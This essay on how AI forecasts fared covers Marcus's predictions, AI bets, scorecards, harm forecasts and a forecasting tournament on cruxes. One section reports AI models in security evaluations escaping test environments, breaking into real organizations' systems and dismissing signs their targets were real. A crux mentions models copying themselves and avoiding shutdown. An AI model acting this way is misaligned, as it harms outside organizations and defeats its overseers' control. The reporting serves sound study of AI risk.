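But this correct prediction does little to distinguish the camps, because Kokotajlo and colleagues had predicted nearly the same thing. In their scenario, the agents of 2025 are impressive in theory but unreliable in practice, and personal assistants struggle to find users. They put much more weight than Marcus did on coding agents, which they expected to begin transforming programming.

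Sixteen out of 17 is also less impressive than it sounds, because at least nine of the 17 predictions were that something would continue, such as hallucinations, copyright lawsuits or weak American regulation of AI. Always predicting no change would have got most of these right too. Three of the nine (unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors) are nearly the same prediction. Marcus's "high confidence" is too vague to test for calibration, since it could mean 90%, in which case he should have expected about 15 hits, or 99%, in which case he should have expected nearly 17.

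Marcus's clearest errors are about money. Looking back on 2024, Marcus admitted to being "flat out wrong about investors" after doubting that OpenAI would get another big funding round. Marcus then predicted, with medium confidence, that 2025 "could well be the year" when the valuations of major AI companies started to fall. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in April to $500 billion in October. A forecast worded that way can't strictly be wrong, but anyone who acted on it would have lost money.

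None of Marcus's 25 predictions is directly about mathematics, although one refers to a bet that includes a task on mathematical proofs. When AI reached Olympiad gold in July 2025, he had therefore made no forecast that this result could prove wrong. A forecaster can have an excellent hit rate without having predicted one of the year's largest advances.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, avoids part of this problem by reviewing the same predictions every year. *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (Brooks, 2025) was the seventh review of forecasts about self-driving cars, AI and space travel that he had dated and published on January 1, 2018. He published another in January 2026. Keeping the list fixed makes it harder to drop embarrassing predictions, although Brooks still chose what went on it.

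### The Olympiad bet

The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky are both in the concerned camp, but they disagreed about how abruptly AI would improve. In November 2021, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI could win math Olympiad gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems in 2025 and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the cutoff for gold.

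Yudkowsky did slightly better. His forecast of 16% was twice Christiano's 8%, which gives him an advantage of one bit on the logarithmic score. Both had thought gold unlikely, and their Brier scores are poor, at 0.71 for Yudkowsky and 0.85 for Christiano. Christiano's forecast was close to the 8.6% that the XPT's experts gave a year later. Fear of catastrophe evidently doesn't determine what someone expects from AI in mathematics, since Yudkowsky and Christiano share that fear but gave different forecasts.

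### Marcus against Brundage

In December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Marcus and Brundage, sets out the terms. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If he loses, he donates $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If he wins, Marcus donates $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice.

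An ordinary adult can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game. Others require expert skill, such as writing legal briefs without inventing cases or producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The hardest are writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays and making Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, all with little or no human help. For the mathematics task, an AI must translate proofs into a form that a computer can check, and it must succeed on all 20 test papers. The bet leaves out robotics. Brundage loses if AI fails three tasks, so failing on books, screenplays and discoveries would be enough.

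At these odds, Brundage needs to be at least 91% sure of winning for the bet to be worthwhile. If the tasks were independent, that would require about an 89% chance of success on each. Marcus needs only a 9% chance of winning, so the odds are strong evidence of Brundage's confidence but almost no evidence of Marcus's. Both men warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. They also promised to donate the same amounts whoever wins, so the result only decides who picks the charities.

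The bet is still open. By Marcus's count, no system had done more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and perhaps none had done any. Since then, AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which gives Brundage a good argument on the scientific discovery task, though the judges would have to decide whether a result in mathematics qualifies. Even if it does, an AI that could write neither the books nor the screenplays would have to do all the other tasks for Brundage to win. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed 54 forecasters giving Marcus an 83% chance early in the bet, but that was before most of the advances of 2026, so it is weak evidence about the odds today.

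The bet's outcome won't show which camp is right about catastrophe, because Brundage shares some of Marcus's worry about rapid progress and thinks it should be restrained.

### What a bet can measure

The odds of a bet limit what probability each side can give the outcome, if both are trying to make money. In one bet about whether the AI market would crash by the end of 2026, a bettor named Remmelt stood to win $25,000 if it crashed and lose $5,000 if it didn't. *our bet on whether the ai market will crash* gives the break-even probability as 16.67%, so Remmelt should have thought a crash was more likely than that, and the other bettor should have thought it was less likely. By early 2026, AI companies' revenue had grown so much that the other bettor asked for payment, months before the deadline.

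Bets at even odds are more informative, because offering one makes sense only for people who think they have at least a 50% chance of winning. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who expected slower progress than people with short timelines did, offered an even bet that no more than one of several milestones would occur before 2026. The milestones included a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU and a training run on hardware worth $1 billion. Traders on the prediction market question *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gave them an 8% chance.

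Bets are a poor measure of belief about catastrophe. In a forum discussion of *AI 2027*, one commenter offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, but conceded that this would not work for people who are certain that AGI will soon bring doom or utopia. Such people expect to be either dead or too rich to need the winnings. They could take cash now and promise to repay more later, but a bank loan might offer better terms. The people with the most extreme views therefore have the least reason to bet, however sincere they are, and a list of public bets will underrepresent them.

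### Why scorecards reach opposite verdicts

AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades prominent public predictions about AI, had settled five of its 11 claims by September 2026, and four were wrong. Those four were Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim about radiologists, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The only correct claim was about the Olympiad gold. This record suggests that people expect too much of AI, while most of the surveys found that forecasters expected too little.

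| Scorecard | Who chose the claims | Who graded them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forecast Ledger | The site, from the "loudest" predictions | The site, with checks by two AI models | 1 of 5 came true |
| Marcus, for 2025 | Marcus | Marcus | 16 of 17 high-confidence claims correct |
| AI 2027, for 2025 | AI Futures Project | AI Futures Project | About 65% of the predicted pace |
| State of AI Report, 2018 to 2025 | The report's authors | The report's authors | 33 of 69 correct, 13 partly |

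The opposite verdicts are compatible because the ledger collects attention-grabbing claims, while the surveys report medians. Suppose 100 people predict when AI will pass some milestone, and their errors average zero with a standard deviation of three years. The five who give the earliest dates will be about six years too early on average. If those five get the headlines, a ledger of headlines will make the group look far too optimistic even though it has no bias. Todd's finding that company leaders were slightly too optimistic while most other groups underestimated progress fits this explanation.

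Deadlines skew the ledger's scored claims further toward extreme predictions. A claim that something will happen by 2025 settles years before a claim that it will happen by 2029, so the most aggressive predictions are the first to fail. Three of the ledger's six open claims were on track in September, but they don't count toward its score. In another open claim, Yann LeCun predicts that human-level AI is a decade away. If he is right, his prediction won't be scored as correct for years.

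The subjects also differ. Three of the four misses are about work that people do, where adoption can lag far behind ability, while many of the survey questions were about benchmarks. Scoring a loose remark also requires someone to turn it into a test. Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. The ledger counts this as correct only if AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021. The number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023, so Hinton's advice was bad. But headcount doesn't show whether software reads scans better than a doctor, which was the other half of the claim.

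Partial credit gives graders more leeway. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, graded its ten predictions from 2025 as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The success rate is 20% if partial hits count for nothing, 45% if they count for half, and 70% if they count in full. The report gives a reason for every verdict and advises readers to treat its partial hits with suspicion. Its grading seems fairly strict. The report claimed five out of ten for the previous year's predictions, and a reviewer in *2025 state of ai report and predictions* thought it could have got away with claiming seven.

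Outside graders can be more lenient than the forecasters themselves. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) judged the scenario's mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated" and only about a month late, since everything predicted for August had more or less happened by the end of September. Five months of predicted progress had taken roughly six months, a little over 80% of the predicted pace. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, reported 65% using other measures and a later cutoff.

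Like Brier scores, hit rates don't show the direction of an error. The State of AI Report found that its misses were mostly about timing. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. It counted this as a miss, though spending later passed that level. Comparing hit rates is also misleading when forecasters take different risks. The report deliberately predicts unusual events, so its 48% hit rate may reflect more skill than Marcus's 94%, which came largely from predicting that things would stay the same.

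Even a correct verdict can mislead if it leaves out probabilities. The ledger credits Yudkowsky with predicting Olympiad gold by 2025, but he had committed only to a probability of at least 16%. If the AI had scored one point less, the ledger would have recorded a miss for a forecast that had leaned the right way.

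## Do forecasts of incidents and harm err in the same direction?

The camps disagree mainly about how much harm powerful AI would do, so harm forecasts are more relevant to their dispute than benchmark forecasts. If accidents and attacks kept happening sooner than skeptics expected, even skeptics who already expect AI to become powerful would find it harder to defend a very low estimate of the risk.

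There is little evidence on how accurate forecasts of harm have been. New benchmark scores appear every few weeks, but serious incidents are rare and companies have reasons not to disclose them. Few forecasters have attached a probability and a deadline to a particular harm, and many of the best-known predictions are warnings too general to score. Epoch AI suspects that respondents to the 2025 survey did worse on AI's effects in the world than on benchmarks partly because good data to extrapolate from was scarcer.

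### OpenAI's ratings of its own models

Most respondents to the 2025 survey were worried about AI, so their answers are some evidence about the concerned camp. Four of the questions were about OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. Under a 2023 framework, the company rated its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas, and respondents gave the probability that each rating would rise by the end of 2025.

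| Area | Rise in question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy (such as avoiding shutdown) | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None, because OpenAI dropped the category |

The average forecast on the three resolved questions was about 52%, and all three ratings rose, so the mean signed error was +48 points. This is weak evidence that the respondents underestimated danger. If their probabilities were right and the questions were independent, all three ratings would rise about 12% of the time. If one general improvement in the models could raise all three ratings, the chance of all three rising could be as high as 30%.

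Only the weapons rating was a surprise. Epoch AI found that many respondents had doubted that models could meaningfully help non-experts. Superforecasters and biologists made the same mistake in a separate study.

Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, expected to leave the weapons question unresolved because OpenAI had replaced its framework in April 2025 and now tracked this risk differently. The organizers eventually counted it as a yes. Leaving it unresolved would have removed the respondents' largest miss and lowered the mean signed error from +48 points to about +38.

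Even with stable definitions, a company's rating is a poor measure of harm. OpenAI's ratings described what a model could do before the company added safeguards, so a rating could rise without anyone being hurt. OpenAI also had to add safeguards before releasing a model with a high rating, which might have made misuse less likely. And OpenAI ran the tests and judged the results itself. The three questions were closer to capability questions than to harm questions, so it isn't surprising that forecasts on them erred in the same direction as most capability forecasts.

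### Public concern about AI

The same respondents overestimated public alarm. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. In late 2024, about 0.4% gave an answer that Gallup classified as the advancement of computers or technology. The median forecast was that this share would reach 2% by the end of 2025, but it reached about 0.6%. Binksmith and colleagues note that 2% was roughly the share of Americans naming crime, education or war in April 2025. Some respondents who forecast more than 5% expected job losses and worries about AI safety to alarm the public.

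Gallup's figure is a crude measure of concern because someone can worry about AI and still think inflation is a bigger problem. In a poll of 1,000 people, the increase from 0.45% to 0.625% would be about two people.

The error also doesn't show that people who fear AI exaggerate its dangers, since the public could fail to notice a real danger. The most worried respondents weren't necessarily the furthest off, either. AI Futures Project reports that its staff did particularly well on this question compared with other forecasters. Cotra's forecast for 2025 was somewhat too high, according to Planned Obsolescence. For December 2026, Cotra again expected 2%, with a 20% chance of 1% or less.

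### Kokotajlo's forecast of AI propaganda

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021), a year-by-year story written before ChatGPT, contains the concerned camp's clearest overestimate of harm. In the story, governments and political campaigns use AI for propaganda on a huge scale by 2024. Campaigns train models to write whatever moves opinion polls, and chatbots nudge their users toward approved views. By 2026 the internet has split into territories with different censorship and propaganda, including one each for the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin. Most people stay in one territory and adopt its opinions.

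Kokotajlo reviewed the story in an interview with the journalist Clara Collier, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He said that he had "basically missed" on propaganda, which had grown less than he feared, and that he was probably wrong about persuasion too. He used to attribute the miss to governments, companies and campaigns being slow to use the technology for bad purposes, but he is no longer sure that this is true.

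He added that the effect of AI propaganda might be as large as he predicted without anyone realizing it, or might be negligible. The people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. This uncertainty is reasonable, but it means no outcome could clearly have refuted this part of the forecast. The prediction that the internet would split is easier to judge, because users would have noticed a split, and it did not happen.

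Kokotajlo's predictions about technology were better. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), an independent review, graded 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 and found 19 entirely correct and seven entirely wrong. The reviewer had the impression that specific technical claims were more accurate than claims about society, and that Kokotajlo had underestimated AI's capabilities. The grades are rough because the reviewer spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition.

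Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, sees the same pattern among AI forecasters more generally. They earned their reputation by taking steady trends in capabilities seriously, but politics and culture have no such trends to extend. This would explain why their social forecasts are inaccurate, but not why they would err toward alarm. Kokotajlo erred in both directions. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and he now thinks the number is in the billions.

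Kokotajlo also seems to have become less worried about propaganda. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, he pointed out that *AI 2027* did not really depict AI propaganda by mid-2026, so the miss applies only to the earlier story.

### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

Many people outside the AI safety community made a similar mistake about the 2024 elections, when people in 72 countries could vote. In January the World Economic Forum called false information the world's most severe short-term risk and warned that AI was amplifying it. Schneier on Security's *AI and the 2024 Elections* (2024) cites a Pew survey from that fall in which nearly eight times as many Americans expected AI to be used mostly for bad purposes in the election as mostly for good. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at Berkeley, described to Michigan Public (2024) the fear that a fake recording or video would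 "set the world on fire" around election day.

Some deceptive deepfakes appeared. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, for example, a political consultant used a clone of President Biden's voice in calls telling people not to vote. But deepfakes did not appear in the large numbers expected. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Images and Deepfakes Had Little Effect on 2024 Elections* (2024) summarizes a Financial Times report that many recent studies found AI misinformation had little or no effect on that year's elections.

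The most detailed assessment is *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It examines every case in the magazine WIRED's database of AI use in the year's elections. In 39 of the 78 cases, nobody intended to deceive. For instance, one candidate who had lost his voice openly used a cloned one to talk to voters. Making each of the 39 deceptive fakes without AI would have cost at most a few hundred dollars.

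Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted this result, arguing that AI makes misinformation easier to create but no easier to distribute, and that distribution is the harder part. They were right for a reason they had given in advance, which is better evidence of understanding than a lucky guess would be.

Kapoor and Narayanan also list earlier fears that mostly did not come true, including those about OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, the American election of 2020 and Meta's release of its LLaMA model in 2023. These errors span several years, which suggests a real tendency to overestimate AI misinformation. However, Kapoor and Narayanan chose the examples and had a thesis to defend. A full test would also include accurate warnings about other kinds of misuse.

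These errors can't be blamed on the concerned camp as a whole. Who Targets Me's *Why didn’t AI ‘happen’ in 2024’s elections?* attributes the warnings mostly to political specialists who did not understand the technology and technologists who did not understand campaigns. Someone in either group could think that AI has almost no chance of causing human extinction. Some people did worry about both extinction and deepfakes. According to The Daily Beast, the Oxford researcher Michael Osborne had warned of existential risk and criticized people who denied the danger of deepfakes, but he later decided that AI would add little to existing misinformation.

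### AI models that broke into real companies

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched records from 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. In each case Anthropic had told the model to break into a fictional target and had said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

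Few forecasters had considered anything like these events, so there are few dated forecasts to compare them with. The 2025 survey had no question about models breaking into real companies. Kokotajlo wrote at length in 2021 about propaganda in 2026, but did not describe AI systems attacking outside companies on their own. He expected that in 2024 AI systems would pursue unintended goals only in obvious ways that developers could quickly correct. That may have been right for 2024, but it would have been much too mild for 2026.

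*AI 2027* came closer. It predicted that AI systems able to find large numbers of unknown security flaws would arrive in early 2027, and Anthropic reported such a model about a year earlier. This forecast was too late, although the scenario's other forecasts were generally too early. However, it concerned a capability rather than a harm such as a break-in at a company.

Anthropic's own expectations were also too optimistic. Companies test models before release partly to predict how they will behave, and Anthropic's tests gave no warning of misconduct this serious. Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and contained both signs that it was simulated and signs that it was real.

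Anthropic's first explanation was also too reassuring. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe that everything they reached was part of the exercise. In September, after a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real and had recklessly pursued the task. In July, it had also drawn some hope from the newest model, which stopped when it realized that its target was real. But when researchers reran that episode from various points, the model usually continued the attack.

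Both camps can find support in these incidents. The models took harmful actions that nobody had intended, as concerned researchers have long warned they might. But Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, coordinated with each other or tried to hide what they had done. The company had also told them to attack something and had removed the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), however, describes a separate incident that did not require a configuration error. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given a model internet access, and it took unauthorized actions online.

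These incidents differ from the loss of control that some forecasters have in mind. In January 2026 Cotra gave a 0.5% chance that, by the end of the year, AI systems would be operating beyond any human control and able to withstand the American military. Nothing close to this has happened, but one year without such an event is almost no evidence that a 0.5% forecast was accurate.

Harm forecasts have not all erred in the same direction. The overestimates were mostly about harms or reactions that depend on many people changing their behavior, such as voters believing fakes or the public becoming alarmed, while the underestimates were mostly about what models could do, or would do by themselves on a computer network. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about distribution, since a model can attack a computer without persuading anyone. But the pattern rests on only a handful of cases and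 is visible only in hindsight, so it needs testing on new forecasts.

### Why incidents are hard to count

The answer to a question about incidents can depend on who looks for them. Suppose someone had asked in early January 2026 whether an AI model would break into a real company's systems by the end of June. On July 1 the answer would have appeared to be no, but by September it was clearly yes, because Anthropic had found a break-in from January. Of the three organizations in Anthropic's first disclosure, the two it reached had not noticed anything. Asking whether an incident happened will therefore often give a different answer from asking whether one became public.

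Incident counts can also rise because people search harder. After one company discloses a problem, others check their records, so a year with more reports may not have had more accidents. To interpret a count, readers need to know how much material people searched. Anthropic's second search covered about 481 million records, compared with roughly 141,000 in the first, and found no further incidents of similar severity. That is much better evidence that there were no others than an absence of news reports would be.

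Databases of deepfakes have the same problem. WIRED's list for the 2024 elections had 78 cases, while a list by the German Marshall Fund, a research organization, had 133, partly because it started in September 2023. A forecast of at least 100 cases would have been right only by the second list. WIRED's list also included a video that used a hired actor and no AI. Neither list measured harm, since a harmless parody and a damaging fake each counted as one case.

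Forecasters can avoid some of these disputes by naming the database, the minimum severity and the date they will use to resolve the forecast. But victims may still fail to detect an intrusion, and companies may not report it. Missing reports make forecasts of harm look too high, which favors skeptical forecasters wherever incidents tend to stay hidden.

### When a warning prevents the harm

A warning can also look wrong because people acted on it. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 elections a 40% chance of a deepfake that misleads at least a tenth of voters if nobody takes precautions. Ten countries respond with precautions that reduce the risk to 10%, and the other ten do nothing. If the forecaster is exactly right about the danger, we should expect one such deepfake in the first group and four in the second. Someone who scores the 40% forecast against all 20 elections will then find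 that only 25% had one and conclude that the forecaster overestimated the risk by 15 percentage points.

Separating the two groups shows that the forecast was sound. If the forecaster had exaggerated and the risk was 10% everywhere, we would expect about one such deepfake among the ten countries that did nothing. If the risk in those countries was 40% and the elections were independent, one or none would occur only about 5% of the time.

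A forecaster can cite prevention as an excuse only if the forecast was conditional on nobody acting. A forecaster who expected half the countries to take precautions should have given an overall probability of 25%. One who gave 40% without any condition misjudged how people would respond, even if the danger was real.

Some evidence suggests that prevention mattered in 2024. Poynter (2024) reports that sixteen American states passed laws on AI in elections, and OpenAI blocked hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the presidential candidates in the month before the vote. Lawfare suggests that public policies and private norms prevented misuse. The R Street Institute credits public awareness and effective detection, but also Donald Trump's relatively wide margin of victory, which was unrelated to prevention.

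But prevention probably doesn't explain most of the miss. Kapoor and Narayanan found that AI misinformation had much less impact than feared in every country that held an election that year, although these countries surely differed in how well they prepared. Safeguards on AI image generators also didn't stop people from editing videos or hiring actors. The News Literacy Project found that such cheap fakes were seven times as common as AI content in misinformation about the American election. If these easily made fakes didn't cause the feared disaster, blocking AI fakes probably didn't prevent it. Blocked requests are also weak evidence of averted deception, because many people want pictures of politicians for jokes or ordinary campaigning.

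Forecasters should say beforehand which precautions would lower their estimate of harm, and by how much. Otherwise they could explain away every miss by saying the harm was prevented. Supporting that explanation also requires evidence that people took those precautions before the harm was due, and that harm was more common where they did not. The same standard should apply to a skeptic who dismisses the intrusions of 2026 as the result of a careless setup. If the skeptic's forecast of few incidents assumed competent testing, the skeptic should have stated that condition in the forecast.

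Unlike election officials, AI developers can remove the safeguards in a simulation and see what happens. Anthropic recreated part of its most serious incident and found that the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. If real intrusions stop while the simulated rate stays near 30%, better containment is probably the reason, and the people who warned of more intrusions were right about the models. If the simulated rate also falls to nearly zero, the models themselves have probably become safer. The inference is uncertain because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

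## What happened when the two camps looked for questions that would change their minds?

In the 2023 project that brought the two camps together, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to work out what evidence would change their minds. This was an adversarial collaboration, which Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. Each side has to describe the other's view fairly, and both have to agree beforehand which results would support which side. These rules make it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

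Nobody can test the catastrophe forecasts themselves, so the participants looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates of the long-run risk and would mostly be known by 2030.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute chose the 22 participants. The 11 skeptics had all put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament, and had impressed the organizers or other participants with their reasoning. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. To find the 11 concerned participants, the organizers began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. They expected these people to put the risk above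 10%, but two initially put it at 4% and 9%.

The project defined existential catastrophe strictly, as extinction or a collapse beginning before 2100 that would keep either the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years.

The work ran through April and May 2023, and the organizers paid participants by the hour. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this could be the most important century in history, and most of them attended question sessions with experts on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. The pair summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The participants spent ten minutes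 forecasting each of 33 of these, and about an hour on each of four further questions, some of them more careful versions of the first 33.

The two camps' estimates of the risk barely moved. The median skeptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant from 25% to 20%. Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. Six concerned participants lowered theirs and none raised them. But three of those six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, gave the response of governments and the public to recent AI progress as their reason, so the debate itself changed minds even less than the medians suggest.

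This is not unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported that no one had, and 41% said it was complicated. But those scholars could usually see the results of a joint study. The participants in the AI project had only agreed on what to look for, and most of the results won't arrive until 2030.

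### Did the camps misunderstand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The camps might not have understood each other's arguments, or they might have disagreed about what would happen by 2030, what would happen later, or how to make predictions in general.

Misunderstanding explains little of the disagreement. In a survey at the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the concerned group's summary of the skeptical case closely matched the skeptics' own. Both summaries included the arguments that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, that killing everyone is very hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical.

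The skeptics also summarized the concerned case well, but they left out the first claim on the concerned group's own list, that humanity's survival would require many things to go right. A reader noted the omission in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results. The missing claim explains much of the gap between the groups. A concerned participant pointed out that skeptics multiply the probabilities of the steps needed for extinction, while concerned people multiply the probabilities of the steps needed for survival. With four steps at 50% each, both calculations give about 6%, which is the skeptic's chance of extinction and the concerned person's chance of survival.

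### How to measure whether a question would change someone's mind

To compare cruxes, Rosenberg and colleagues used two measures, both based on the logarithmic score. Let U be the catastrophe and C the event that the crux asks about. P(U|C) is then the probability of catastrophe if C happens. The distance between two probabilities p and q is their Kullback–Leibler divergence:

d(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

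Someone who believes p should expect their logarithmic score (base 10) to be this much better if they report p instead of q.

Value of information (VOI) is the distance that one person expects their estimate to travel when they learn the answer:

VOI = P(C) × d(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × d(P(U|not C), P(U))

Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much closer two people should expect to be afterwards. If their estimates are a and b, their disagreement is D = d(a, b) + d(b, a), and

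VOD = D now − [w × D if C happens + (1 − w) × D if it doesn't]

Here w is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for C, computed from the geometric mean of their odds. A positive VOD means the answer is expected to bring their probabilities closer together, and a negative VOD means it is expected to move them further apart.

The crux with the highest VOD by 2030 was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar project would conclude that leading AI models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside a controlled setting. The table shows the answers of two participants, whom the institute calls Blake and Yael.

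| | Chance of this finding | Catastrophe by 2100 | If METR finds it | If not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (skeptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

For Yael, d is 0.0066 if METR makes the finding and 0.0016 if it doesn't, so the VOI is 0.315 × 0.0066 + 0.685 × 0.0016, or about 0.0032. That is 1.35% of the VOI of the most informative question possible, whether the catastrophe happens, which is 0.234 for Yael. Blake's estimate hardly depends on METR's answer, so his VOI is less than a millionth.

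To calculate the VOD, we take the geometric mean of Blake's odds (0.176) and Yael's odds (0.460) that METR would make the finding, which is 0.285, or a probability of 22.2%. Their disagreement, now 0.493, would rise to 0.696 if METR made the finding and fall to 0.401 if it didn't. Weighting those outcomes by their probabilities gives an expected disagreement of 0.466. Rosenberg and colleagues give the reduction from the current level as 5.35%.

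They also express this as a 5.35% reduction in the gap, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48. Averaging the two possible gaps with the same weights gives about 21.7 points. Either way, the answer should close the gap by about one point. The project's headline result, that one of its best cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap, comes from Blake and Yael because they were the median of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant.

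### Why the best crux closes so little of the gap

Yael's answers follow the rule that forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Yael sees a 31.5% chance of moving to 30.5% and a 68.5% chance of moving to 19.4%. Weighted by those chances, the average is 22.9%, which is Yael's current forecast. VOI can still be positive because it measures the size of the possible changes, and sizes don't cancel out.

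One skeptic discovered this rule during the project. On a call, the skeptic guessed they had a 50% chance of changing their forecast over the next seven years, almost certainly upward, and then realized that the forecast must already be too low. They raised it tenfold, though only to 0.00001%.

Blake can still expect the gap between their estimates to shrink, even though Yael doesn't. Blake thinks the finding is less likely than Yael does, and so expects Yael's estimate to fall to about 21% on average. If they had agreed on the probability of the finding, neither would have expected the gap in percentage points to change on average, because Yael would remain more worried than Blake whatever METR reported.

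A good crux is therefore a question that the camps expect to resolve differently and whose answer would change at least one camp's estimate of the risk. Another pair, Flint and Riley, had a question that came close. Flint gave the METR finding a 1% chance and Riley gave it 55%, and learning the answer should remove 23% of their disagreement. Most of the other candidate questions failed at least one of these conditions. For example, the median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the American government would require testing of AI systems before deployment by 2030, and the median skeptic gave 10%, but the median participant in each camp said that the answer wouldn't affect their estimate of the risk.

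Very low estimates also limit how likely a large increase can be. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, because their current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might later hold, and a 10% chance of 1% already contributes 0.1%. The cruxes also cover only seven of the 77 years up to 2100. Several cruxes together might close more of the gap than one, but their effects can't be added because the questions overlap. The institute didn't ask participants how they would react to combinations of answers.

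The METR question would bring the two camps closer only if METR doesn't make the finding, and then almost entirely because Yael would become less worried. If METR does make it, Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly change, so the gap between them would grow to about 30 points.

### What each camp wanted to know

The table gives each camp's median forecasts for some of the leading cruxes, all of which will be settled by about 2030, and for a mathematics question that turned out to matter for another reason. The medians in a row can come from different people, so they need not average out as Yael's forecasts do.

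| Crux | Chance: concerned / skeptical | Concerned estimate of catastrophe: if yes / if no | Skeptical estimate: if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds dangerous autonomous abilities | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Major powers at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
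| Widely accepted theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Top superforecasters 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% / 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| Developer disables a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 17.8% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
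| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematics problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

For both camps, the most informative question was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. A change of mind among alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would greatly reassure the concerned group but leave the median skeptic's view unchanged. This question was therefore the most likely to widen the disagreement between the camps, with an expected increase of about 10%. If people whose judgment you trust have changed their minds by 2030, something has probably happened that would convince you too, so participants probably didn't mean that they would simply follow their peers.

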